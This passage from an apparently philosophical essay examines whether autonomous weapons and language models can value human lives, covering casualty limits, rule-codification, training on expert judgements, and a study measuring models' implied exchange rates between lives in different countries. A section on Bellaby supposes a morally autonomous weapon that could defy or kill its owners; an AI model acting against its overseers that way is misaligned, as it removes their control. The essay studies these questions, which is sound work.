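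This works because all three combatants are legitimate targets, so nobody has to justify attacking one of them instead of another. The choice does need justifying when it determines whether bystanders die. Suppose the weapon in the valley finds two identical tanks, one beside an empty barn and one beside a house with a family of three inside. Both tanks belong to the permitted category, and both attacks are within a limit of three deaths. The software ranks targets by distance, so the weapon attacks the tank beside the house, which is 200 metres closer, and the family dies.

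A micro-choice like this has the effect of a value judgement, because it settles something that a person in the same position would have to judge. A person who knew the facts and still chose the nearer tank would be treating three lives as worth less than 200 metres of flight. The weapon made no such judgement, because it compared only distance. It is like an officer who never asks who lives in the house. Her order has the same result as it would if she held the family in contempt, even though she has no opinion of them.

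Heller (2023) argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that autonomous weapons carry out targeting rules people have programmed and decide nothing themselves, so whenever one kills, a human has decided to kill. He points out that the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine in range rather than a particular one, and that soldiers have long fired into areas without knowing exactly where the enemy was.

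Heller is convincing about the tank but less so about the family. The commanders accepted up to three deaths in each attack, but they may never have considered whether the weapon should attack a nearer tank rather than one with nobody beside it. If they didn't, no human decided that these three people should die rather than that the weapon should attack an equally good target beside an empty barn.

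Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, argues that it makes no moral difference whether software or an office full of workers carries out a set of decision procedures. An office that ranked targets by distance alone would kill the same family. The only value judgement involved, if any, would be a careless one made by whoever wrote the ranking rule.

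Engineers could remedy this by making the weapon choose the target with the fewest expected deaths whenever two targets are equally valuable. It would then attack the tank beside the barn. How a weapon ranks targets within a category therefore affects civilians too, so the people who set the category also have to choose the ranking or accept the engineers' default. Leveringhaus finds the deaths that autonomous weapons cause as a side effect more morally troubling than intended ones, though mainly because the weapons are unpredictable. But the family beside the tank would be at risk even if programmers could predict everything the weapon did.

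### Don't soldiers follow other people's limits too?

Suppose a pilot is ordered to bomb a bridge if no more than three civilians will die. She chose neither the target nor the limit. If following a limit set by someone else shows that a weapon does not value lives, it seems to show the same about her. Leveringhaus (2013) observes in *Much Ado About Killer Robots* that the whole point of having a military is that "you don't choose your own targets". In his later chapter, he describes the NATO pilots who bombed from 15,000 feet during the Kosovo war. They received coordinates, released their bombs and flew home without seeing the targets, and he finds it hard to imagine that the value of human life was at the front of their minds.

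Soldiers closer to the fighting may not think about it either. In Zając's examples of decisions in small units, one soldier destroys a tank because he is afraid it will kill him, while another thinks an $80,000 missile is a good trade for a tank worth several million. Arandjelović goes further and contends that professional soldiers seldom kill for the right reasons. He says they have given up the decision about whether to go to war to institutions that have repeatedly proved to be poor moral actors. He asserts this more than he demonstrates it, but it doesn't need to be true of every soldier to raise a doubt about the comparison with machines.

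The objection applies to everyone, not only soldiers. People get their values from parents, teachers and religions, and from brains that evolution shaped. Nobody chooses the values they start with. If a preference that comes from outside can't be moral, nobody has moral preferences.

This is a good reason not to base the case that the weapon doesn't value the lives it spares on where its limit came from. The more promising replies are that people can understand a limit they are given, question it and refuse to follow it.

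### Understanding the number

Suppose a clerk types 300 instead of 3 as the casualty limit. The pilot would probably query the order, because she knows that the number stands for dead people and that hardly anyone would accept 300 deaths to destroy a bridge. The weapon would apply either limit in the same way. Engineers could make the software flag any limit above 20, but a mistaken 19 would still pass, and the weapon would not understand why 300 was wrong.

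In a 2013 article, Leveringhaus follows the philosopher Peter Strawson in holding that something is a moral agent only if we would be justified in praising or blaming it. If the strike went ahead and killed 200 people, we could blame the clerk, and perhaps a pilot who never asked. It would make no sense to blame the weapon, and its owners would just correct the number.

Understanding alone is not enough for a moral preference. Arandjelović discusses a comparison between a morally perfect robot and a sociopathic soldier who always obeys orders and never happens to receive a wrongful one. He reports that the philosopher Susanne Burri rejects this comparison because the soldier is far from perfect and behaves well only while a decent superior keeps him in check. But the comparison fits a weapon that has been given a penalty for civilian deaths, since its good behaviour also depends on its superiors.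 The soldier understands what a civilian is and what it means to die, but he has no moral preference for sparing anyone because their deaths don't matter to him.

### Questioning and refusing it

People can also argue about whether a number is right. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, whom Zając quotes, thinks a nation must trade its own soldiers' lives against enemy civilians' lives at roughly one to one. Zając considers a real case in which an American captain was under fire with two wounded men. After trying other ways to get the occupants out of a building, he fired missiles at it, knowing that a mother and her child were inside. Assuming the wounded men would have died without evacuation, Hurka's rate would permit this, but not if the building had held two mothers with two children each.

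A weapon that allowed one civilian death for each soldier saved would give the same two answers, but Hurka has a reason for his rate. He thinks a nation may favour its own civilians, but not its soldiers, over enemy civilians. If he were persuaded by the objection that the soldiers had accepted the risk of dying and the child had not, he would allow fewer civilian deaths per soldier. He also says the comparison is not precise enough to rule out killing 101 civilians to save 100 soldiers, whereas the weapon would not allow the 101st death.

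The objection about the child could not affect the weapon. No information it could collect about the target or the building would change the exchange rate it applies to civilian lives.

A defender of the parity objection might reply that physical causes change people's minds too. Arandjelović stresses that the brain obeys the laws of physics just as a boiling kettle does. That is true, but the two changes still have different kinds of causes. The officer who decided that she had been unfair to civilians, and lowered her limit, was responding to something that bears on whether the limit was right. When a technician raises the weapon's price from 1 to 2, the change comes from a keystroke, and another could just as easily have lowered it to 0.01. This doesn't rule out building a machine that revises its price for the officer's kind of reason, but the weapon in the valley doesn't do that.

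Leveringhaus puts the most emphasis on a soldier's ability to refuse an order. Soldiers have often held their fire when they had orders to shoot, and he mentions pity, empathy and mercy as motives, whereas a weapon that has selected its target will carry out its programming. But a weapon can also call off an attack, for example if two more people walk into the house and its estimate rises above the limit. This is similar to what Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires of attackers, who must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive.

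A pilot can call off an attack that the casualty limit allows, whereas the weapon stops because of the limit. If the estimate is exactly three deaths, she can decide that this is too many for destroying the bridge and turn back. Leveringhaus concedes that high-altitude bombing makes it harder to revise a decision to kill, but someone in the aircraft still has to press the button. Not every refusal is moral, though. A pilot might turn back out of fear, and a jammed release mechanism would spare the same people.

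These abilities show that people can keep to a limit for moral reasons, but not that they usually do. A pilot who would have bombed the bridge whatever limit her orders set has kept to the limit without valuing the lives it spared. This supports the parity objection's point about people, but it only gives us reason to think less of her obedience, and doesn't show that the weapon has a moral preference. To find out whether the pilot values those lives, we would need to know what she would do if her superiors raised the limit to 100, whereas the weapon would attack whenever its estimate was 100 or lower.

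## Could any machine judge what a human life is worth?

None of the weapons described so far could object to a casualty limit. But somebody might one day build a machine that receives an order allowing three civilian deaths, decides that three is too many for an attack on a truck, and lowers the limit for that reason. The strong conclusion is that nobody could ever build such a machine, because judging what a life is worth takes something no machine can have. The usual candidates for what machines lack are an ability that nobody can write down as rules or teach by example, and a capacity to act for reasons, to feel or to be conscious.

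### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor devised a ladder that helps to locate the dispute. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, distinguished four kinds of agent:

- An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions do good or harm, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. A cash machine checks the customer's balance and pays out the right amount.
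- An explicit ethical agent can pick out the ethically relevant facts in many kinds of situation, work out what to do, and find a reasonable solution when principles conflict.
- A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, which means having thoughts that are about something. Moor's example is a normal adult human.

A weapon that follows a casualty limit is an implicit ethical agent. The limit restrains it much as a daily withdrawal limit restrains a cash machine. Arkin's ethical governor is harder to classify, because it stores prohibitions as formulas and applies them to changing situations. But if a prohibition conflicts with the mission, the governor does not have to resolve the conflict, because its designers did so when they fixed the order of the checks. Moor accepted that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of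 degree.

The strong conclusion concerns the top two rungs. Moor believed that explicit ethical agents could one day act from ethical principles, not merely in line with them, and he left open whether a machine could ever be a full agent. If judging what a life is worth takes only the abilities of an explicit agent, the strong conclusion is probably false. If it also takes consciousness or free will, the conclusion depends on whether a machine could have those. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, rejects the ladder and argues that the "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all.

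In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor also proposed testing a robot by asking it to justify its decisions. If its justifications were at least as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, we would have evidence that it was competent in that area. Language models can now write fluent moral justifications, which makes the test easier to run but less conclusive. A weapon could choose a target by comparing points, and a separate program could then write a persuasive justification that had no influence on the choice. So we would also need to check whether the stated reasons affect the decision. For example, if one stated reason is that a family is in the house, the decision should sometimes change when the family leaves.

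### Can anyone write the judgement down as rules?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that moral judgement is not codifiable, meaning that no list of rules would let somebody without moral understanding reach the right answer in every case just by applying it. If a weapon's software can only apply such a list, it can't do what a morally competent soldier does.

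Suppose a rule allows a weapon to attack a tank whenever it expects two civilian deaths or fewer. The weapon finds a tank whose crew has stopped to pull two children out of a burning house. The rule permits the attack, but most people would want the weapon to wait, so the programmers add an exception for rescues. The enemy then starts carrying a wounded villager on every tank it sends into battle, and the exception protects all of its tanks. The programmers can write an exception to the exception, but they would do so because they had judged the result to be bad, and that judgment would not have come from the existing rules.

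Purves and colleagues point out that philosophers with very different theories accept the need for judgement. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, wrote that nobody can frame rules of conduct that need no exceptions. W. D. Ross, who thought we have several basic duties, held that when duties conflict we can only study the situation until we form a considered opinion about which matters more. Even if a moral theory is simple, somebody still has to work out what it requires in a particular situation.

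This is convincing about rules that people could write down, but a computer can follow rules in a different sense. Nobody can list rules that pick out a tank from every angle, in every light and under every kind of camouflage, yet trained software recognises tanks quite well. Each step of its calculation follows a rule for adding or multiplying numbers, and none of these rules is about tanks. A program could likewise give good moral verdicts without containing any moral rule that a person could read. Moor similarly replied that if people act ethically without an algorithm, they must do it some other way, and he asked why a robot couldn't have a similar procedure.

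To rule that out, Purves and colleagues need the further claim that the human ability depends on something no program could reproduce. They consider the suggestion that engineers might one day replicate a human brain and its mind, but answer that only a small minority are confident of this and that many philosophers find the best-known counterexamples conclusive. Those counterexamples are about consciousness and understanding, though, so the argument no longer rests on whether anyone can write morality down.

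### Why rules are hard to follow, and why that may not matter

Even written rules are hard for machines to follow. In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2024) identifies three reasons this is true of the laws of war.

Laws can forbid, require or merely permit an action, and they differ greatly in how specific they are. At one extreme, a computer command tells a machine exactly what to do in a single condition. At the other, a moral principle such as "treat people with respect" covers countless situations without describing any of them. Most laws fall somewhere in between.

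The laws of war are also vaguely worded. Article 57(4) of Additional Protocol I requires forces at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Schieman notes that this rule could be very strict or very loose depending on the standard of reasonableness, so the reader has to know how a particular community uses the word. He has the same problem at home. He tells his son not to hit people but means something like "never hit a person unless they are physically harming you", and he struggles to say exactly when hitting is justified.

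Finally, people rarely apply one law by itself. The 1907 Hague Regulations forbid killing enemies "treacherously", which lawyers have generally read as a ban on assassination, although the sentence alone doesn't make that clear. Schieman calls this the problem of global reasoning. In his military example, the first Geneva Convention protects medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. In recent counter-insurgency wars, soldiers' orders have often let them fire on unmarked vehicles, even ones that seemed to be carrying the wounded. The law's purpose of helping the wounded applied to these vehicles even without the protective sign. But fighters also used unmarked vehicles to recover weapons. A soldier has to consider all of this together before deciding whether to shoot.

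Schieman calls it an empirical question whether machines can overcome these problems, and says that nature has already solved them in human beings. So his argument is a reason to doubt confident predictions that weapons will comply with the law, but it doesn't show that no machine could overcome these problems.

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016), the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh argues that rules make morality easier for machines, because much of the most important part of our moral and legal lives consists of making ourselves follow rules, which is what computers do best. He thinks perception is the hard part. A program can easily suggest a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, but will struggle to see that a patient is in pain. He suspects that a machine general would be easier to build than a machine soldier. His imagined program, "WebGeneral", would ask platoon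 leaders about the risk to soldiers, the risk to civilians and the importance of the target, then authorise or refuse the mission.

But somebody has to tell WebGeneral how important the target is. In this example the platoon leader decides that, and the decision is already part of the evaluative judgement. Another of MacIntosh's examples also relies on a human judgement. He imagines a sentencing machine that gives lighter sentences to offenders who show more remorse, but a human interviewer first has to rate the remorse from one to ten.

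MacIntosh considers what he calls the deliberation conception of law, on which lawyers argue about inherently ambiguous rules and several readings of a case may be defensible. He argues that a machine could cope with this too. It could pick one of the competing interpretations at random, search past cases for statements that support it, and arrange them into an argument. If it found no support, it would try another interpretation. People who didn't know about the random choice might find the verdict plausible, and MacIntosh thinks that "good enough is all that law ever is."

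This might work for a boundary dispute between neighbours. But if both two and 20 are defensible limits on civilian deaths for some target, one family could live and another, beside an identical target, could die only because the machine drew different numbers. The machine can also produce an acceptable verdict without judging that it is right. It would have produced an equally good argument for 20 if it had drawn that number first, so its reason for choosing two can't have been that 18 more deaths would be wrong.

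MacIntosh has a better reply to critics who say that machines can only follow rules and never discover them. He points out that people could program rules for finding rules, much as a constitution sets rules for making laws, and that only a few moral principles are candidates for this role, such as maximising happiness or respecting natural rights. He expects that philosophers will eventually unify them. But a machine can't use a principle that nobody has found yet, and the existing principles conflict in the cases that matter here, such as whether an army may kill one bystander to save two others.

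### What could a machine learn from teachers who disagree?

If nobody can write the judgement down, engineers could try to teach it to software by example. They would collect descriptions of thousands of possible attacks, ask experts which ones would kill too many civilians, and train the software on the answers, as they use labelled pictures to train software to recognise tanks. The training would work well only if the experts gave reasonably similar answers.

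Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2020 as *Unreliable protection*. They gave proportionality dilemmas to legal and moral experts in 11 countries, military officers in two countries, and laypeople. The dilemmas concerned how many civilians an attacker may kill as a side effect of striking a legitimate military target. The researchers assessed whether the experts agreed with one another, responded to the factors that ought to matter, and resisted biases.

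The experts did not reach reasonable agreement on the number of deaths, but the experts and officers in *Unreliable Protection* responded well to the relevant factors, unlike the laypeople. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2024) describes an experiment in which 331 lawyers and legal academics judged the targeted killing of suspected terrorists. Their judgements of proportionality also responded to relevant facts.

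These results are compatible. Suppose one expert would accept one civilian death to destroy a supply truck and three to destroy a command post, while another would accept 10 and 30. They agree that the command post justifies three times as many deaths as the truck, so software trained on their answers could learn that ratio. It could then warn a commander who had set a higher limit for trucks than for command posts. But it couldn't learn from these two experts whether the limit for a truck should be one or 10.

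The software would still produce a number, which would depend on how the engineers measured error. Suppose five experts say that an attack on a bridge may kill at most 0, 1, 2, 10 and 37 civilians. If the training procedure squares each error and adds up the squares, the total is lowest at the average, which is 10. If it adds up the sizes of the errors without squaring them, the total is lowest at the middle answer, which is 2.

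| Limit the software gives | Total of the errors | Total of the squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 | 1,294 |
| 10 | 54 | 974 |

An engineer might choose between these measures for purely technical reasons, and that choice could multiply the number of permitted deaths by five. The choice of which experts teach the machine also matters. If the engineers leave out the expert who said 37, the average falls from 10 to about 3.

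They could also ask each expert a yes-or-no question, such as whether the attack may kill five people. Two of the five would say yes, so the software would learn to give a score of 0.4. When the target is a tank, a score of 0.4 means the identification is uncertain, and a closer look will usually settle it. For the bridge, the score accurately reflects that 40% of the experts would allow the attack. Asking more experts would make the percentage more precise, but it would still only predict what experts say, not whether they are right.

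Engineers could instead train a machine only on cases where nearly all the experts agree, and have it refer everything else to people. That would be a sensible design, but people would still make the difficult judgements.

None of this shows that a machine couldn't form its own judgement. Human experts disagree with one another, and nobody concludes that they aren't judging. The experiment does show that a machine couldn't get an agreed answer by copying experts, because they don't have one.

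### Can a machine acquire virtue by learning?

The philosopher Don Howard thinks learning could let machines do more than copy human moral judgment. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* (2023) accepts that no set of rules can cover every contingency, and proposes adding machine learning to a design like Arkin's. Howard draws on virtue ethics, which starts from good character instead of rules or consequences. People would train autonomous systems, much as parents bring up children, until the systems acquired "habits of moral response".

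Arkin objects that nobody can see how a trained network reaches its decisions, so the operator can't predict what the robot will do and the robot can't explain what it did. Howard replies that people are somewhat unpredictable too, and that their explanations are rationalisations of choices they have already made. He asks why we should demand more of robots, and mentions research on extracting understandable rules from trained networks.

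Howard is right that people often rationalise, but an explanation given afterwards can still change what someone does next. An officer who tries to explain why she risked more lives in an enemy village than in a friendly one may find that she can't, and so treat the villages alike in future. If a separate program writes the robot's explanations and nothing feeds back into its decisions, failing to explain one decision won't change how the robot makes the next.

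Others object that people don't agree on which morality to teach. Howard answers that moral diversity could be as valuable among robots as it is among people, and that health-care robots in Saudi Arabia and North America might rightly follow different customs about touching patients. For weapons, he points to the consensus in the widely ratified law of war. That consensus covers the wording of the rules, but the 2020 experiment suggests that it doesn't extend to how many people an attack may kill, which the machine would have to learn.

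Another problem with learning from examples, Schieman argues, is that a machine trained only on lawful attacks would not learn that targeting civilians is always illegal. At best, it would learn something close to that law. Suppose the training records contain 100,000 lawful attacks, none of them aimed at civilians. These records fit both the rule "never aim at civilians" and the rule "never aim at civilians unless the military gain is larger than any in these records". The rules differ only in cases outside the records, such as one where killing a civilian scientist would end the war, and the machine would face such a case only after it was deployed.

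Howard's design partly avoids this, because he wants to keep Arkin's explicit prohibitions and add learned habits. Engineers could program in the ban on attacking civilians and leave proportionality to training. But then the training would cover only the question the teachers disagree on most.

Schieman also distinguishes complying with a rule from following it, drawing on the philosopher Paul Boghossian. Someone follows a rule only if they accept it and their acceptance explains what they do. Schieman is wearing shoes as he types, so he complies with a possible rule that requires shoes at the computer, but he isn't following it. A machine that has learned the patterns in lawful attacks may comply with the law in the same way. He has some sympathy for people who would settle for compliance, since civilians might be safer with machines that merely complied than with human soldiers. He also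 thinks trained networks cope badly with cases unlike their examples. This criticism is weaker now that newer models handle many unfamiliar tasks, but it is still hard to know which rule a network has learned.

Zając charges that a weapon trained on human judgements would only be imitating moral reasoning. Copying can't be the whole problem, because children copy too. A small boy says sorry because his father tells him to. A few years later, he may complain that his father never says sorry himself. He is then using what his father taught him to criticise his father, and he might be right to do so.

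Training software to predict commanders' decisions works against that kind of correction. Suppose the commanders allowed five civilian deaths near enemy villages but only one near friendly villages, for the same kind of target. Software that reproduces this bias will score better than software that doesn't. Engineers could penalise it for treating similar cases differently, but they would have to specify which differences count, including whether a villager's nationality does. The engineers, not the software, would then be the ones identifying the unfairness.

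The charge of imitation therefore holds against software that only learns to predict its teachers, but it does not show that no machine could do what the boy did. In Aristotle's ethics, good habits are only the beginning of virtue, because a virtuous adult also understands why the habits are good. Howard explains how a machine might acquire the habits, but says much less about how it would come to understand why they are good.

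### Does a judge have to act for reasons?

Purves and colleagues have a second objection, which would apply even if engineers solved all these problems and built a machine whose verdicts were always right. They imagine a racist soldier who longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity. His country goes to war for a just cause against a state where many of them live, so he enlists, and he kills only enemy fighters whom he may lawfully kill. He acts as a decent soldier would, but out of hatred, and many people think this makes a moral difference.

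If it does, a person making a moral decision has to act for the right reasons as well as do the right thing. Purves and colleagues argue that a machine can't act for any reasons. On one common account, acting for a reason means having a belief and a desire that together move you to act, as when someone wants to protect a family and believes that waiting will do so. On another, it means taking some fact to count in favour of the action. Purves and colleagues deny that artificial intelligence has beliefs and desires, or that it can take anything to be a reason. The weapon that subtracts a point for each death contains a number that represents three deaths, but in their view it doesn't regard those deaths as a reason to hold fire.

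A functionalist would disagree. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever does a certain job, regardless of what it is made of. Fear, for example, is whatever state is caused by danger and makes a creature flee or hide. On this view, a machine would take the presence of a family as a reason if that information made it less willing to attack, and if it could cite the family when asked and revise or drop the reason after hearing a good objection. The weapon that subtracts points fails the last condition. A more sophisticated machine might meet all three, and a functionalist would then see no grounds for the critics to require more.

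Moor defends this approach against several doubts about machines:

- To the objection that a robot lacks consciousness, he replies that a chess computer lacks it too and still plays chess well. What matters is that the machine gets the necessary information and processes it acceptably.
- To the objection that it lacks free will, he replies that people need freedom largely to resist temptation, and engineers could build robots without selfish temptations, "more like angels than we are".
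- To the objection that it lacks empathy, he replies that a database of human needs, with the signs to watch for, might let it infer what it can't feel.

Moor thinks machines' lack of common sense is a more serious obstacle than any of these, but it is a practical one that might shrink as they improve.

The chess example shows that a machine can do well without consciousness when there is an independent measure of success, but it leaves open whether that is possible when there isn't one. The rules of chess define checkmate, so anyone can see whether a program has won without asking what it understands. We have no comparable test of whether a machine was right that three deaths were too many. We can compare its answers with people's, but the experts disagree. We can also examine its justification, but then we need to know whether the justification played any part in the decision.

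The reply about free will is stronger, and other philosophers have supported it in different ways. Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, uses a version of a thought experiment by Harry Frankfurt. Black is about to shoot Jones. Scientists have secretly put a chip in Black's brain that will make him shoot if he changes his mind. He doesn't, so the chip does nothing and he shoots by his own choice. Black could not have avoided shooting Jones, yet he seems responsible for it. If he is, we can't rule out that a machine is responsible just because its programming fully determines its behaviour.

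### Does it have to feel anything?

Some philosophers think that moral judgement requires sentience, the capacity to feel. Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies" and argues that they can't respond to reasons or govern themselves because they aren't sentient. On this view, a machine can record that burns are painful without grasping what is bad about them.

A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they can still learn that it is wrong to burn someone. So a judge doesn't need to have had the particular feeling at stake. But these people have felt fear, sadness and disappointment, and they may understand other people's pain by comparison. A machine that had never felt anything would have nothing to compare it with, so the example doesn't show that a judge can do without feeling altogether.

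Zárdai assumes that a machine with all the other abilities needed for moral responsibility would also be conscious, because many of those abilities involve experience. Sharing someone's grief, for instance, involves feeling it and reflecting on the feeling. If he is right, engineers wouldn't have to add consciousness separately, but they couldn't build an unfeeling machine that judged as people do.

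MacIntosh is torn on this question. He lists four conditions for a full moral agent. It must be able to choose something because it is arguably the right choice, justify the choice and respond to opposing arguments, learn from others and from experience when it has made a moral mistake, and have goals of its own. He thinks the ability to suffer would also be ideal, but perhaps not strictly necessary. In place of sympathy, a machine might have a disposition that makes it less likely to adopt a goal the more that goal interferes with other people's goals. Programmers could give it this disposition without knowing how to give it feelings.

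By the end of his article, however, MacIntosh doubts that this is enough and concludes that a "fully moral and legal agent must care." If a machine doesn't care whether its goals are achieved, its judgment that something is good is "merely information" for us. We might learn from its reasons, as we might from a very good book. He adds that such a machine could be fit to rule us but not to vote with us, because voters are supposed to express their own interests, and it would have none.

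MacIntosh allows that an unfeeling machine could reach a judgement and denies only that it would have a stake in it. Whether a moral preference requires such a stake depends on what a moral judgement is.

### What is a moral judgement?

Suppose a machine reports that three civilian deaths are too many to accept for destroying a depot, gives an excellent justification, and then attacks the depot anyway. Did it judge that three deaths were too many? Philosophers give three main kinds of answer.

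Some hold that a moral judgement is a belief. Judging that an attack would be wrong is then like judging that a bridge is unsafe, and people can hold either belief without acting on it. On this view, the machine may well have made the judgement and ignored it. To make the judgement, it needs something that works as a belief about right and wrong, and some way of finding out what is right. Feelings might help it find out, but they aren't part of the judgement. This view is the most favourable to machines. Still, someone who thinks that beliefs require consciousness could accept it and hold that no machine makes moral judgements.

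Others hold that a moral judgement is a motivating attitude, such as disapproval. On this view, someone who sincerely thinks an attack is wrong must be at least somewhat reluctant to carry it out, and a machine that calls the attack wrong but shows no reluctance has only produced a sentence. Whether a machine that reliably held back would be making a moral judgement depends on what disapproval is. A machine could probably disapprove if that only takes a settled plan not to do something, but if disapproval is an emotion that one has to feel, the machine would need feelings.

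Psychopaths are a test case for both views. They may know, without caring, that other people call an act wrong. Purves and colleagues suppose that psychopaths can't appreciate moral reasons at all, but acknowledge that the evidence also fits the view that psychopaths recognise moral facts but aren't moved by them. If psychopaths judge that murder is wrong and remain indifferent, a moral judgement can't simply be a motivating attitude, and an unfeeling machine might be able to make one.

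A third group, following Immanuel Kant, sees moral judgement as an exercise of practical reason, the ability to work out what to do and to govern oneself by the answer. MacIntosh sets out Kant's idea that we may act only on principles we could consistently want everyone to follow. A commander tempted to give less weight to enemy civilians' lives would have to ask whether she could want every commander to do the same, including the one whose guns are aimed at her own town. On this view, the machine that condemned the attack and then carried it out was either irrational or not really governing itself. To make moral judgements at all, it would need goals of its own and the ability to reject a principle that failed Kant's test.

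MacIntosh thinks engineers could give a machine goals much as parents give them to children, building in some and letting experience shape the rest. He would still want the machine to be able to defend those goals. A weapon whose limit on civilian deaths comes from a commander or from training can't do this. A machine that could would have a good claim to be judging in the Kantian sense, whether or not it felt anything.

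The conclusion that no machine could ever judge what a human life is worth therefore depends on two controversial claims. The first is that moral judgement requires a certain capacity, such as felt disapproval, and the second is that no machine could ever have that capacity. Showing that present machines lack feelings doesn't establish the second claim, because future machines might have them. Even proof that no machine could ever feel wouldn't settle the matter for someone who thinks that a judgement is a belief and that beliefs don't require feeling. Nobody has established both claims. Functionalists have described how a machine might judge what a life is worth, but they haven't shown that anyone has built one.

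### Would anyone want a weapon that could judge?

Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, argues that a machine that was a full ethical agent would be too unreliable to use as a weapon, because it could defy its owners. Such an agent needs autonomy, which he distinguishes from acting autonomously. A machine acts autonomously if nobody supervises its decisions. It has autonomy only if it can reflect critically on everything people gave it, even its most basic principles, and reject it. Without that ability, even software that learns is bound by its programming.

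He suggests what it might conclude if its designers started it off with the principle that everyone has an equal right to life. It would have no reason to value its own side's citizens above the enemy's, so it might decide that killing its owners would do less harm overall. It might also question why humans should count for more than other species, or look decades ahead and decide that hunger or global warming was a more urgent threat than the war.

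Bellaby requires a machine to judge its principles by some standard, to be able to revise that standard by another, and so on without end. That is more than people do. The officer who lowered her casualty limit used one conviction, that it is unfair to value her own troops above civilians, to correct a habit, and she didn't have to question the conviction at the same time. A machine that could correct some of its principles in light of others would have much of what Bellaby finds missing in present weapons, and it would be less likely to reason its way to attacking its owners.

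Soldiers can also reflect and refuse orders, and armies still rely on them. Bellaby himself says that soldiers should refuse unjustified orders. But soldiers make up their minds separately, so a battalion rarely changes its view of the war overnight. If an army ran the same software in 1,000 weapons and gave them all the same information, one new argument could change the behaviour of all of them at once. If the argument were good, none of them would take part in a massacre, but if it were bad, the army might have no other weapons left to stop them.

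Zárdai describes a related dilemma. If a machine lacks abilities very like a human's, it can't make moral judgements as people do and should not decide whom to kill. If it has them, he thinks it would be cruel to create it only to send it out to kill and be killed. The point about cruelty depends on his assumption that a machine with those abilities would be conscious. Someone who thinks an unfeeling machine could make moral judgements could reject this dilemma but would still face Bellaby's.

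Engineers might reduce the danger Bellaby describes by letting the machine only tighten its commanders' limits on attacks. It could lower the casualty limit they set but never raise it, and it could refuse any attack but never start one they had forbidden. This would let it refuse to bomb a truck if it judged three deaths too many, while preventing it from choosing to bomb its owners. Bellaby could object that such a machine doesn't fully govern itself, but armies place a similar restriction on soldiers, who may refuse an unlawful attack but may not launch one because they disagree with their orders. People could still die because the machine refused to attack, for example if the target were a rocket launcher about to fire on a crowded town.

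## Do language models have stable preferences about human lives?

If a researcher makes a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, choose between saving ten people in one country and one person in another, it will usually give an answer. When a weapon subtracts a point for each civilian death, we know that an engineer put that penalty there. The source of a language model's answer is much harder to identify, because nobody enters a value for a life into the model.

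Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing. People then rate its answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they liked. The writing is full of views about whose deaths matter, found in obituaries, war memoirs, and newspapers that give one death more space than a thousand others, and the raters have views of their own. The finished model's answers may imply a number of lives in one group that are worth one life in another, even if nobody decided on one.

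The argument against moral preferences in weapons relied on people fixing the target categories and on learning affecting only how well a weapon performs within them. General language models complicate this argument because they have no fixed list of targets and their training material includes value judgements about almost everything.

### Five hundred states of the world

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's choices are consistent with one another. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and showed them in pairs to 23 language models. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to reply only "A" or "B".

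A language model can give different answers to the same question, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair of outcomes they tested 20 times, ten times with the options in each order. If a model chose to save a child in 18 of the 20 answers, they recorded a 90% preference for saving the child. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs. The team tested 8,965 of them, concentrating on pairs whose ranking was still unclear from earlier answers.

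They then gave each outcome a utility, a score for how strongly the model favours it. Because the answers vary, each utility is a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is

**P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))**

The function Φ turns the gap between the two means into a probability, which is 50% if the means are equal and about 84% if the gap equals the square root in the denominator. A computer adjusts the means and variances until these probabilities match the recorded answers as closely as possible.

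The researchers tested the scores on pairs they had left out of the fitting. The scores correctly predicted GPT-4o's preference for 92.0% of these pairs, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. The scores generally fitted larger models better. In the largest, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, the horse to a mug and the mug to the kayak.

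This is good evidence that the choices aren't random. It is weaker evidence of stable preferences about lives, because any model that can interpret English can rank a new species in the Amazon as better news than an asteroid. A ranking can be very consistent overall and still be unreliable on the few comparisons about whose life to save. A system can also have a utility function without valuing lives, as the weapon with only a casualty limit showed.

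### How choices become an exchange rate

Researchers might ask a model to choose between saving one person in Southland and several in Northland, two invented countries. They ask each question 20 times.

| Northland lives on offer | Answers that save the one Southlander |
|---|---|
| 2 | 19 |
| 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 5 |
| 50 | 1 |

The answers split evenly at ten, so the implied exchange rate is ten Northland lives for one Southland life.

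Mazeika and colleagues don't need to find that even split directly. They fit a curve for each country,

**U(N) = a ln N + b**

where N is the number of lives saved, b is the utility of saving one person, and a measures how quickly utility rises with the number of people. In the example, a is 1 for both countries, while b is 0 for Northland and 2.3 for Southland. Saving one Southlander therefore has a utility of 2.3. Saving Northlanders reaches the same utility when ln N = 2.3, which gives N ≈ 10.

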